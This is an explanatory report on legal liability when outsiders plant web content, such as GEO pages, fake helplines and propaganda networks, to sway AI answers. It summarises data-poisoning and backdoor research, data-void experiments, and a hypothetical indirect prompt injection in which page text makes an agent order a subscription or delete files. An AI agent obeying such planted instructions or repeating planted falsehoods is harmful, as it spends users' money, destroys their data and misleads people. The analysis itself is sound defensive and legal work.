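# Who is responsible when outsiders manipulate AI answers through public web content

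## How public web pages shape AI answers, and who is involved

AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the public web. Many of them also search the web before answering, and Google shows an AI-written summary, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to change what these systems tell other people. Companies do this to sell things, fraudsters to steal, governments to persuade, and some people for fun.

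When manipulating an AI answer harms someone, it is often unclear who should be held responsible. The person who published the false page is the obvious candidate, but may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay. Also involved are the website that hosted the page, the AI company whose system relied on it, and the user who believed the answer.

Planted content is material that someone publishes on the open web to change what AI models say, and the planter is whoever publishes it or pays for it. This includes pages that many businesses write so that AI systems will mention them, a practice marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO), and some of those pages are honest. Planted content reaches an answer either because the model learned from the page during training or because the system fetched the page when the user asked.

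### Pretraining

A language model first learns from a body of text called its pretraining data. For Claude Opus 5, this text amounted to more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

To get text into a model's training data, a planter first has to publish it, either on their own website or on somebody else's. If they post on somebody else's site, for instance in a comment box, the site's owner decides who can post and what stays up. Next, a crawler, which is a program that visits web pages automatically, has to copy the page. Anthropic and OpenAI run their own crawlers, and Anthropic also draws on Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Site owners can turn crawlers away through a file named robots.txt. OpenAI treats a refusal of its training crawler, GPTBot, as a sign that it should not train on the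 site's content. The developer (the company that trains the model) then extracts the plain text, removes duplicates, filters out what looks like junk and trains on the rest.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted reader comment would end up in training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of some 180,000 pages from Common Crawl. In a simulation, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters behind Dolma 3, an openly published training dataset. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 0.13%, or roughly one page in 750. That is small, but Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The filters were designed to remove poor-quality text, not deliberately planted comments. The estimate is uncertain because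 the researchers posted nothing on live websites, whose spam defences might stop many comments, and because other developers filter differently.

Text that gets into a model's training data does not necessarily change its answers. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 documents were enough to compromise models of every size they tested, up to 13 billion parameters. However, they were planting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that set off abnormal behaviour, rather than beliefs about the world. Graf and colleagues tested something closer to a belief, a preference for one brand over another, in much smaller models. The preference took hold clearly in pretraining, but most of it disappeared in the larger of these models when the researchers trained them further to follow instructions. On this evidence,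 planting text in pretraining data is an uncertain way to make a finished chatbot repeat a particular claim.

### Retrieval

Retrieval means fetching web pages when a user asks a question and using them to write the answer. The system first turns the question into search queries, often several at once. In an example from Google, a question about a lawn full of weeds leads to separate searches for herbicides, chemical-free removal and prevention. A search engine looks up the queries in its index, its stored record of the web, and a ranking system picks the most promising pages. The model then writes an answer from these pages, usually with links.

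Someone who plants content on the public web controls only its wording and where to post it, while the AI company controls most of what happens next, including which sites its system favours. Google, for example, says it applies stricter standards to sources when people ask about subjects such as health or money.

The host site sits between the two, and in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) see the main weakness at this point. AI companies decide which sites to cite, while other people decide who may post on those sites. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 platforms linked to sources that ten AI search tools cite heavily or widely. Fifteen of the platforms had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting.

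Site owners can keep their pages out of AI answers. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for search and training, so a site can block only the search crawler. Google announced a test of a similar control for AI Overviews in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. These controls protect publishers who do not want AI companies to use their work, but they do little against planters, because planters want their pages to be used.

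A link under an answer does not prove that the answer came from the linked page. Liu and colleagues planted 27 articles and collected 1,004 answers from AI tools over the following week. The tools cited the articles in 17.5% of answers, but the planted names, phrases or figures appeared in only 7.5%.

### Speed, tracing and correction

Planted web content can appear in AI answers within a day when the tool retrieves web pages. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain recounts publishing a joke article about his own hot-dog eating, which Google and ChatGPT were repeating within 24 hours. In a trial purchase by Liu and colleagues, one tool cited posts from a paid vendor within an hour. Someone who relies on planted content being included in pretraining has to wait for the next model. Anthropic released Claude Fable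 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and its knowledge ends in June, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for the earlier Claude Fable 5. Content that a model has learned by its cutoff can stay in the model for as long as people use it.

Retrieval also makes answers easier to trace, because there is usually a link to follow. But Germain points out that some links lead to pages that do not contain the stated fact, and Liu and colleagues note that a web address does not show who owns the account behind a post or who paid for the post.

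When an answer draws on pretraining, it has no link to a source page. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is my chatbot poisoned by disinformation?* describes training data as the place "where citations and sources vanish". Outsiders can seldom find out whether a given page was even in the data. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training content, but Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 describes the crawled sites only in broad terms, such as technical documentation and reference sites. *GPAI Training Transparency*, AI Accountability Lab's review of 80 such summaries, reports vague and incomplete information. The developer therefore has the best evidence, and it may well be the company that the injured person wants to sue.

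Retrieved and learned claims differ most in how they can be corrected. If a false claim comes from a retrieved page, the host can delete the page, or the AI company can drop it from the index or rank it lower. This works fairly quickly but not immediately. Liu and colleagues deleted all their test articles after eleven days, and some tools still cited them during the next four days. Deleting a page does not change a model that has already learned from it. Graf and colleagues write that fixing the model may require retraining from scratch, and Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* likewise predicts that repair will often take retraining rather than a patch. Further training may weaken a planted idea, as it did in the brand experiment, but that experiment did not test it as a remedy for a specific falsehood. The difference matters for notice, which means telling a company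 that specific content is false or unlawful. A company can act on notice about a retrieved page within days, but it may have no comparable fix for a claim inside the model.

### The parties

- The planter may be a business, a fraudster, a government or an agency working for one of them. It may also be a loose crowd: AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit forum with 46,000 followers devoted to feeding false claims to AI systems.
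- The host site carries the planted content and sets the rules for posting.
- The crawler operator or dataset maker, such as Common Crawl, copies pages in bulk and passes them on.
- The developer trains the model and decides what data and sources it uses.
- The deployer offers a service built on a model, whether its own or someone else's. Air Canada was a deployer when its chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline then refused to honour.
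- The user asks the question and may act on the answer.
- The person harmed is often the user, but not always. Schneier on Security's *AI and Liability* (2026) mentions the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac, who sued after a Google AI summary wrongly identified him as a sex offender. Someone in that position can lose work or reputation without ever having opened the product, seen its warnings or accepted its terms.

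One company can fill several of these roles. Google crawls the web, runs the index, trains the model and offers AI Overviews to the public. The host site may also belong to the same corporate group. Liu and colleagues found that Doubao, the chatbot of the Chinese company ByteDance, took 25.9% of its citations from sites that ByteDance owns or is closely tied to, more than 13 times the share that the other tools gave those sites. A company in that position can hardly argue that it has no responsibility for the sites' posting rules.

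### Five test cases

The following cases are invented, but each resembles things that have happened or that researchers have shown to be possible.

1. Someone with a grudge posts on a public forum that a named accountant went to prison for fraud, which is untrue. A prospective client asks an AI search tool about the accountant, reads the accusation in the answer and hires someone else.
2. A fraudster posts a phone number on several websites as an airline's customer-service line. A traveller asks a chatbot for the airline's number, calls the fraudster and pays a sham rebooking fee.
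3. A seller invents a skin patch that supposedly measures blood sugar and publishes fake reviews of it. A pharmacy's shopping chatbot, which runs on another company's model, recommends the patch to a customer, who pays and receives nothing. In a worse version a useless patch does arrive, and the customer trusts its readings and falls ill.
4. A network of websites with money from a foreign government publishes hundreds of near-identical articles claiming that election officials destroyed ballots. Chatbots repeat the claim, at first from retrieved pages and later perhaps from training. Many people are misled, but no single person has a loss that a court could easily measure.
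5. A user asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, to compare prices for printer ink. One of the pages it opens contains text telling AI agents to order a yearly subscription, and the agent orders one with the user's card. In a second version the text makes the agent delete the user's files.

The planted text in case 5 need not be false. It works as an instruction, and security researchers call the method indirect prompt injection.

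### Planted falsehood and model invention

An AI answer can be false without anyone having planted the falsehood, because language models sometimes produce false statements that appear in no source. Researchers call these hallucinations. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) lists hallucination and false web content retrieved by the search as causes of wrong answers in AI search. Recent models still hallucinate. Anthropic reports that when Claude Mythos 5.1, a version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, has no sources to consult, it declines factual questions less often than its predecessor and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

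Suppose that in case 1 there is no forum post and the AI tool made up the prison term. The accountant suffers the same loss but has no planter to sue, and the AI company cannot claim that it merely passed on another person's words. Better screening of sources would not have prevented the error. If the post does exist, the company can point to a deliberate wrongdoer, and the accountant can ask why the tool relied on an anonymous post for such a serious charge.

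A false answer can also combine planted content with the tool's own error. The poster may have written only that the police questioned the accountant, and the tool may have turned this into a conviction. Other answers rest on web text that nobody planted for an AI system to find. One example is the advice to put glue on pizza, which Google's early AI Overviews became known for.

Proving which of these happened can be hard. Liu and colleagues could prove it because they invented names and figures and first checked that these appeared in neither web searches nor AI answers. An injured person rarely has such clear evidence. If an AI answer links to a page with the same falsehood, that is a good sign that someone planted it. A missing link does not rule out planting, because the model may have learned the claim in training.

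### Legal terms

A person is at fault if they caused harm on purpose or through carelessness. Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness, so under it the pharmacy in case 3 could owe compensation even if it had taken every reasonable precaution.

Causation is the link the law requires between someone's conduct and the harm. It is in doubt in case 2, for example, because the fraudster's crime came between any carelessness by the developer and the traveller's loss.

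In defamation law, publication means communicating a statement to someone other than the person it is about. One reader can be enough, such as the prospective client in case 1.

Immunity is a statutory rule that shields an intermediary, such as a website, from liability for content that other people supply. The best-known example is Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996. The EU calls its versions safe harbours. Congress wrote Section 230 for services that carry other people's words, but an AI answer is usually new text that a model composes from those words.

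## When influencing an AI answer is wrongful, and what the person who does it owes

Trying to influence AI answers is not wrong in itself. A museum that posts its opening hours in a form chatbots can read is helping its visitors. Features that might make influence wrongful include falsity, concealed sponsorship, fake independent sources, intent to harm, and instructions that human readers cannot see. The following examples test each of them:

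- A maker of coffee machines publishes an honest product page, laid out so that AI systems can read it easily.
- A website ranks the ten "best" coffee machines, and the maker in first place paid for the position.
- A trade association lobbies against a sugar tax by publishing articles, some of them through groups that it funds.
- A government runs a propaganda site that looks like a local newspaper in another country.
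- A site owner sets up a "tarpit", which feeds junk text to AI crawlers that ignore the site's refusal.

### Testing the criteria

A test based on falsity clears the honest product page and condemns a propaganda site that invents events, but it misses the paid list, where every description may be accurate and the ranking is a matter of opinion. It also misses lobbying and propaganda that rely on a careful choice of true facts. 陈 and 朱 (2026), competition-law scholars at Nankai University, argue in *厘清GEO“优化”与“投毒”边界* that a company can likewise use GEO to push an AI system towards a one-sided conclusion with statements that are not obviously false individually. The test also catches jokes, honest mistakes and tarpits, which few people would put in the same class as fraud.

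Concealed sponsorship covers the paid list if it has no label, the lobbying articles if the groups hide their funding, and the disguised propaganda site. This criterion is harder to apply to AI answers, because a planter may label a page "sponsored" and the AI company's system may drop the label from its answer. In an article from the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, the standards specialist He Yanzhe says that AI models could already label commercial content without technical difficulty. Some of the duty to disclose therefore belongs to AI companies, although a planter who counts on the label disappearing is also at fault.

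Fake independent sources matter because an AI system may treat repetition as agreement. According to Li Chaozhuo, a cybersecurity professor cited by Caixin Global, a model cannot reliably distinguish real agreement between sites from fake agreement. Someone who posts the same praise under fifty invented names misleads people even if the praise is accurate, because it looks like the opinions of fifty people. But as 陈 and 朱 argue, frequent posting does not by itself make promotion unlawful, and the coffee-machine maker may openly praise its machines on its own site as often as it likes. For the lobbying campaign, it matters whether the groups have real members with their own views.

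Whether the planter knew the content was false is a more useful test than whether they intended harm, and many legal rules use it. Intent to harm is a poor test because most people who buy or sell deceptive GEO want money and have nothing against the users they mislead, while a journalist who truthfully reports a company's safety failures may hope the company suffers. Intent does affect how serious a wrong is. The poster with a grudge in case 1 deserves harsher treatment than someone who confused two accountants with the same name.

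Hidden instructions are wrongful even on an otherwise honest page. Suppose the coffee-machine maker adds white text on a white background telling AI systems to recommend its machines. Every visible word may be true, but users cannot see why the AI tool recommends the product. Some hidden text is acceptable. Google, for example, allows text that only screen readers can detect if it is meant to help the people who use them.

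The tarpit is the hardest example. Fast Company Middle East's *What are AI tarpits?* explains that a tarpit sends crawlers to automatically generated pages that link only to more such pages. The text is false, only crawlers are meant to see it, and some owners hope it will make chatbots worse. But the crawler's operator can avoid the trap by respecting the site's refusal to be crawled, and nobody is likely to believe that water is the colour of pepperoni, one of the article's examples. This defence is weaker if the false text is plausible. A tarpit that generates wrong drug doses, or false claims that real people committed crimes, could hurt users and bystanders who had no part in ignoring the site's refusal.

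The examples suggest that influencing an AI answer is wrongful when someone knowingly or carelessly misleads the answer's readers about the facts, who is behind a claim, or how many independent people support it. It is also wrongful to give the system hidden instructions that work against its user. Under this working definition, a disguised propaganda site is wrongful even when its articles are accurate, because it misleads readers about who is behind them.

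### The planter's own liability

Few laws mention AI answers, so the planter's liability mostly depends on older rules about the harm in question.

The poster in case 1 would normally be liable for defamation, since falsely claiming that a named accountant went to prison is a standard example of it. Forum readers saw the post, so this liability does not depend on AI. The accountant will also want compensation for the harm done when a client read the claim in an AI answer. Under the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US case law, the original speaker is liable for harm from repetition that the speaker could reasonably expect. English courts follow a similar rule. Courts developed it for human repeaters such as newspapers, but AI search tools now routinely draw on forum posts, so a poster can reasonably expect them to repeat a claim.

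Case 2 is fraud, even though the traveller saw only the chatbot's answer and never the fraudster's web pages. The fraudster lied again on the phone. Under the Restatement, a lie told to one party can also be fraud against another if the liar expects the first to pass it on. The UK's Fraud Act 2006 expressly covers false statements submitted to a machine, with or without human involvement.

In case 3, the fake reviews are unlawful whether or not a chatbot repeats them. A US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) rule in force since October 2024 bans them, with penalties that can exceed $50,000 per violation. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 also ban them, and the UK act lets the regulator fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. Australian consumer law has a broader ban on misleading or deceptive conduct in trade,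 and people who lose money because of such conduct can sue. In the United States, competitors can sue for false advertising under the federal Lanham Act but consumers cannot, so the customer would have to sue for fraud or under state consumer law.

Some of these laws also cover the paid "best of" list. The EU directive bans advertisements disguised as editorial content, and the FTC rule bans a business that controls a review site from presenting the site as independent.

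The main rules for the election articles in case 4 are those on foreign influence, which target concealment more than falsity. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register and label their material, but only if they act within the United States. The UK's National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to interfere in British politics for a foreign power by misrepresentation, which can include presenting true information misleadingly. Neither law compensates the people who were misled. China's Ministry of State Security has accused hostile foreign groups of using GEO to spread rumours, according to *解决AI数据“投毒”问题,刻不容缓* in the trade newsletter 数据猿.

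The hidden text in case 5 is closer to hacking than to advertising. US federal law punishes anyone who knowingly transmits a command and thereby intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. This law could cover the version in which the agent deletes files, although the person who planted the text would argue that publishing a web page is not transmitting a command. The unwanted subscription looks more like ordinary fraud.

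### The GEO trade and China's response

Chinese regulators have applied general laws of this kind directly to GEO. On 15 March 2026, the state broadcaster's annual consumer-rights programme showed how GEO firms get products, including an invented one, into chatbots' recommendations. In *3·15晚会丨AI大模型遭“投毒”?*, the transcript published by the news site 环球网, one seller says that the firm served more than 200 clients in a year and can put a client in the top three on any AI platform. The seller adds that the firm has to keep publishing because the AI systems' algorithms change every week.

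In a typical job, as described in 北京青年报's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026), the firm chooses which AI platforms and search terms to target, then plans content about the client's product and where to place it. It asks the chatbots the same questions before and after, and counts the job as done if the product now appears. Many buyers are small or new brands that cannot afford advertising on large platforms. Honest GEO can follow the same steps, so regulators have to look at the content.

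Caixin Global reports that some listed companies also meet GEO vendors before publishing their earnings, to shape the answers investors get from chatbots. The service costs about 50,000 yuan a quarter, and vendors also use it to plant damaging information about competitors.

Lawyers disagree about whether China needs new law. Most authorities and commentators think existing advertising, competition and consumer law covers GEO abuse, according to GALA's *Regulating AI Marketing in China*. Zhao Binghao, a law professor cited by Caixin Global, argues that legislators designed those laws for traditional media and left liability and penalties for GEO abuse unsettled. Enforcement since the broadcast suggests existing law reaches the clearest cases, but it also supports Zhao's call for higher penalties.

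In June 2026 a district regulator in Beijing fined the GEO firm Baifu 50,000 yuan, about $7,400. Baifu had claimed a 49% market share and a 99% renewal rate without a source for either figure, and had decorated its office with six worthless award plaques, according to 每日经济新闻's *6块荣誉牌匾是假的，“市场占有率49%”也是假的，百付科技被罚5万元并道歉* (2026). Baifu also used AI tools to write promotional articles for its clients, and sent the articles to media brokers for publication without checking whether they were true. The company apologised but said the case concerned only its own advertising.

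In October the regulator in Shenzhen fined another small firm the same amount. The firm had tested AI models to learn which sources they tend to cite, then posted invented industry ratings on several social platforms, according to IT之家's *给AI植入广告涉“虚假宣传”，深圳一家GEO服务商被市场监管局处以5万元罚款* (2026). The regulator classed this as false advertising. By Caixin Global's figures, the fine equals the quarterly fee from one listed company, so it is unlikely to deter a firm with many clients.

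Both regulators could point to invented figures. This made their task easier because 陈 and 朱 explain that a false ranking can be unlawful in China even if no AI system ever cited it and no consumer believed it. Proving that a GEO firm disrupted an AI service is harder. One bad answer is not enough, since the same question can produce different answers. The two scholars recommend repeated tests over time, together with records of what the firm posted and when.

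Clients can be liable as well as GEO firms. 陈 and 朱 would usually place the main responsibility on a client who ordered invented rankings or knowingly allowed them, and would also hold the GEO firm liable if it made up the data or knowingly helped. Liao Huaixue, a lawyer, says in the World Internet Conference's article that pleading ignorance does little to help a brand in regulatory proceedings, because the brand starts the campaign and benefits most from it.

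The best-known court judgment concerns a supplier of tools for people who plant web content. Two companies ran an AI writing tool that produced product recommendations in the style of a well-known social media platform, with one click and without anyone having tried the product. The platform sued, and Jiang (2026) reports in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme* that the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court ordered the companies to pay it 100,000 yuan. The companies argued that their tool was neutral technology, but the court looked at how they used it. They aimed it at one platform, encouraged users to post experiences that nobody had had, and sold memberships for 40 to 168 yuan. The court held that the platform's stock of authentic posts was a competitive interest worth protecting. It also found that the companies had failed to take reasonable care in how they ran the tool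 and in the purpose it served, according to the Hangzhou government's *China's first AI-generated 'social recommendation post' case*.

The judgment is relevant because AI answers can draw on fake posts of this kind, and a company can be liable for supplying the means to write them. However, the case did not concern chatbot answers, and the compensation went to the platform, not to misled shoppers.

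A later judgment, from a district court in Wuxi, also does not address AI answers. A software company used AI to write many articles reviewing a rival's product, and published them on its own website with links to its own software. The court found unfair competition because the company diverted the rival's search traffic, and added that the articles polluted online data, according to 第一财经's *惩治利用AI引流等新型不正当竞争，最高法发典型案例* (2026). The Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in September 2026. The award was only 3,000 yuan, and a judge explained that the warning mattered more than the sum, according to 荔枝新闻's *关注！用AI写竞品测评引流被判赔3000* (2026). As of October 2026, Chinese media do not appear to have reported any court judgment against a GEO firm for manipulating AI answers.

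Other measures have been softer. Some chatbots began to label commercial content more clearly after the broadcast. Pentzek (2026) reports in *China Wrote The First GEO Rulebook After A TV Scandal* that China also has voluntary GEO standards covering vendor contracts, pricing and manipulation. The trade has continued under gentler names. 北京青年报 found firms that used to offer to influence AI answers now selling "source management".

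### Google's spam policy

Private companies can act against planters without going to court. A website can lose its place in Google's results for practices listed in Google's spam policies. Google used to define spam as content designed to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". The current definition adds attempts "to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". Google made the change on 15 May 2026 and called it a clarification of existing rules, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026). The old wording fitted AI answers badly. A planted page no longer has to persuade a reader on its own, and may only need to become part of the answer, as Ticong (2026) points out in *Google's AI Search Can Be Tricked by Fake Web Pages*.

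The policies closely match several of the test cases: fake customer-service contact details (case 2), mass-produced pages that exist mainly to manipulate rankings (case 4) and text that human visitors cannot easily see (case 5). Google can push offending sites down its results or remove them without identifying the planter, proving that anyone lost money or finding a court with jurisdiction. But victims receive nothing, and the planter can start again on a new site. The policies also largely leave Google to decide when trying to influence AI answers, as the maker of the honest product page does, becomes manipulation.

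Website owners sometimes sue search engines for demoting or removing their sites. In *Search King v. Google*, Search King had arranged paid links on websites that Google ranked highly, and Google lowered Search King's ranking. A federal court in Oklahoma dismissed the claim in 2003, holding that the First Amendment protects a ranking as an opinion. In *e-ventures v. Google*, Google had removed 231 of a publisher's websites as spam. A federal court in Florida let the case proceed in 2016 because the publisher alleged that Google's real motive was to suppress competition. The next year the court ruled for Google, comparing its decisions about search results to those of a newspaper editor. Trial court rulings do not bind other courts, but these two suggest that demoting planted content carries little legal risk in the United States beyond the cost of defending a lawsuit.

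The risk is greater in the EU, where the Digital Markets Act requires the largest search engines to rank sites fairly and without discrimination. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google was unfairly demoting news publishers that carry content from commercial partners. The investigation concerns Google's policy against placing outside content on an established site mainly to benefit from that site's ranking. A planter who pays a newspaper to host a promotional article can also benefit from the newspaper's ranking.

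Google now applies that policy differently in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Its staff no longer demote such pages there by hand, but its systems may rank them separately from the rest of the site. Separate ranking should remove much of what the planter paid for, but Google says it is not automatic. Publishers can take disagreements to outside dispute resolution. The change applies only to this policy, so Google can still remove a fake airline helpline everywhere.

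### Why suing the planter often fails

Often the injured person cannot identify the planter. The accountant in case 1 can ask a court to order the forum to hand over the poster's account details, but many US courts first require evidence that the claim has merit. Even then, the details may lead only to a throwaway email address. If many people took part, as in the Reddit forum devoted to misleading AI systems, each may have contributed too little to be worth suing.

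Planters abroad are hard to hold liable even when their names are known. A court in the claimant's country may lack jurisdiction over them, and a court in their own country may refuse to enforce the first court's judgment. US courts, for instance, do not enforce foreign defamation judgments that fall short of American free-speech standards. If the planter is a foreign government, as in case 4, state immunity will usually block a claim for damages.

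Winning does not guarantee payment either. In 2023 a US jury awarded $148 million to two Georgia election workers whom Rudy Giuliani had falsely accused of fraud. Giuliani filed for bankruptcy within a week, and the workers later settled. Liability insurance rarely covers deliberate wrongdoing. For the traveller in case 2, a lawsuit would probably cost more than the sham fee, even if the fraudster still had the money.

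Finally, the planter may have broken no law. The articles in case 4 accuse election officials in general, but defamation law usually requires a statement about an identifiable person or a small group. Commercial content can be just as hard to challenge. 陈 and 朱 imagine a company that floods several platforms with claims that are not clearly false individually but together tilt an AI system's recommendation. A customer who bought a poor product as a result would have to prove that the campaign as a whole was misleading and that it changed the answer.

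## What AI companies could foresee

In negligence law, a company is normally liable only for a kind of harm that it could have foreseen. Harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the company's position would have recognised a real risk of it, even if they could not have predicted the exact events. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case decided by the House of Lords in 1963, post office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole and was severely burned in an explosion. The explosion was not foreseeable, but the boy won because burns from the lamps were. Many US courts reach similar results by asking whether the harm came from one of the risks that made the conduct careless. German courts exclude harm that only an extraordinary chain of events could produce.

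Whether the harm was foreseeable depends largely on how generally a court describes it. In case 1, the AI company will say that it could not have known someone would lie about this accountant on that forum. The accountant will reply that people lie on the internet all the time. The company's description is so narrow that it would excuse almost any defendant, while the accountant's is so broad that it would make almost any harm foreseeable. A more useful description, between these two, is that outsiders publish false claims on subjects that little else has been written about, and an AI system repeats the claims to users as fact.

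Courts judge a defendant by what people knew at the time, so the date matters as well. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), two hospital patients sued after contaminated anaesthetic paralysed them in 1947. Disinfectant had seeped into the anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers. The patients lost because doctors in 1947 did not know this could happen, although they did by the time of the trial.

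Courts also expect specialists to know what other competent specialists know. A developer with its own security researchers can therefore foresee more than a pharmacy that rents a chatbot. Before holding a company liable for harm it could foresee, a court must also decide whether the company owed a duty of care and what reasonable care required.

### Tests with invented facts

Thomas Germain's hot-dog article, published in February 2026, showed how little effort someone may need to plant false information in AI answers. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, Germain took about 20 minutes to fool the chatbots with a contest that never happened. Google's Gemini repeated the article almost word for word, and ChatGPT also used it. Anthropic's Claude did not, but Gizmodo notes that it may have been slower to pick up the page.

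The test was easy in one respect because nobody else had written about hot-dog eating among technology journalists. When a reporter at Business Insider published a rival article claiming the title, the chatbot she tested still named Germain. In the Scientific American interview, Germain suggests that his claim had an advantage by then because the BBC and several blogs had written about it. Changing an answer may be much harder once other pages cover the subject.

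Google and OpenAI told Germain that they already knew about the problem and were working on it. After the BBC published the story, both companies' systems stopped presenting Germain as a champion, but correcting that answer had not removed the underlying weakness. Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic police officers who were good at hula-hooping, and Google's AI Overview was still repeating it when the interviewer looked it up during the conversation.

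The Chinese consumer-rights programme of March 2026 tested a more dangerous kind of product. Its reporters invented a wristband, the Apollo-9, with "quantum-entanglement" sensors and a blood-sugar monitor that did not pierce the skin. *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning* (Cheng, 2026) reports that they used a GEO service to publish more than a dozen promotional articles, and that two leading AI models were recommending the wristband within hours. ByteDance responded that such systems did not affect its chatbot, Doubao. Alibaba said that they did not affect the core reasoning ability of its Qwen model. Even if that is true, a model can reason correctly from a false page and still recommend a product that does not exist.

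*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that shows how often planted content fails to appear, which neither demonstration does. A data void is a subject that people may search for but on which little reliable information exists. The researchers invented claims on 56 such subjects, published one web page about each, and questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. Of 504 answers, 149 used or cited the planted content and another seven only listed the page as a source, or 31% in total. The study cost $1,080.

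The website hosting the page mattered most. Pages on a website more than six years old appeared in 56% of answers, compared with 29% for pages on new websites that the researchers had submitted to Google. Pages on new websites that they had not submitted never appeared. False details attached to a recent event worked best, and conspiracy theories worked worst. Sceptical questions drew more warnings but had no clear effect on whether the planted content appeared. Overall, 109 answers, or 22%, used or cited the content without a warning.

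These figures do not give the risk for an average question. Guerra and colleagues chose subjects with almost no competing information, and their questions named the planted subject. They did not test whether a parent who asks which supplements are safe would be told about an invented one. However, they used only one page per subject, and a real campaign may use hundreds. Liu and colleagues also planted invented facts and found them in a much smaller share of answers, 7.5%.

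AI companies had reason to expect this weakness before any of these tests. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, introduced the term "data void" in 2018, and the problem was already familiar from ordinary search. In May 2024, after AI Overviews had advised people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, publicly blamed data voids for some of the errors. She also said Google had limited its use of user posts in answers where they could give misleading advice. So by then Google knew that unreliable pages could fill such gaps, and it had a partial remedy.

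### Fake helplines

Fraudsters have already used AI answers to reach victims. In August 2025 The Washington Post reported that Alex Rivlin, a Las Vegas business owner trying to call the cruise company Royal Caribbean, had dialled a number from Google's AI Overview. Rivlin gave card details to an impostor who offered to book a shuttle, and later found fraudulent charges. The newspaper also found impostor numbers in ChatGPT's answers. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported that fraudsters were planting false phone numbers for airline reservations, including for Emirates and British Airways, on hacked official websites and on platforms such as YouTube and Yelp. Aurascape found such numbers in answers from Google and Perplexity.

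These reports show that the method works, but not how many people have lost money or how much. Victims may not remember where they found a phone number, and many will blame the airline or their own carelessness. But this kind of fraud was familiar long before AI answers. In 2018 Google restricted advertisements for independent technical-support services worldwide because it could not reliably tell honest providers from fraudulent ones.

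### The dispute over "LLM grooming"

"LLM grooming" means flooding the web with propaganda so that AI models learn or retrieve it. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, used the term in February 2025 to describe the apparent purpose of the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that mostly republish material from Russian state media and similar sources. The network published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but one of its English-language sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a month. This suggests, but does not prove, that the articles were meant for machines. Propagandists may also publish in bulk to impress the people who pay them.

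NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had already warned of the general problem in June 2024, when *Top 10 generative AI models mimic Russian disinformation claims* (Sadeghi, 2024) reported that chatbots repeated stories from fake local news sites in about a third of answers. For *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread, asking about each claim in three ways. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest. In 56 answers, they linked to Pravda articles that contained false claims.

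*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025), published in the Harvard Misinformation Review, reached a very different result. In April 2025 the researchers put 13 questions to four chatbots from two countries, repeating each question several times. Only 5% of the 416 answers supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed. The researchers concluded that chatbots cited these sites mainly because no reliable source had covered the subject, and found little evidence of successful grooming.

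Much of the difference comes from the questions. A third of NewsGuard's questions imitated a propagandist seeking help to spread a falsehood, and some included instructions for bypassing the chatbot's safeguards. The rest were neutral or assumed the claim was true. NewsGuard told Deutsche Welle that false answers to these ordinary questions made up about 16% "of all cases", according to Walter and Muros (2025), in *Fact check*. If this means 16% of all 450 answers, chatbots gave false answers to about 24% of ordinary questions and 53% of propagandist questions. If it means 16% of answers to ordinary questions, the rate for propagandist questions was about 69%. On either reading, NewsGuard's headline figure overstates the risk for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true.

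The subject of the question also matters. Alyukov and colleagues asked chatbots three questions about false claims that major media had widely debunked, five questions taken from NewsGuard, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. Of the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites, 20 were to the questions about obscure details, 14 were to NewsGuard's questions, and none were to the questions about widely debunked claims. Chatbots apparently had better sources for the well-known claims.

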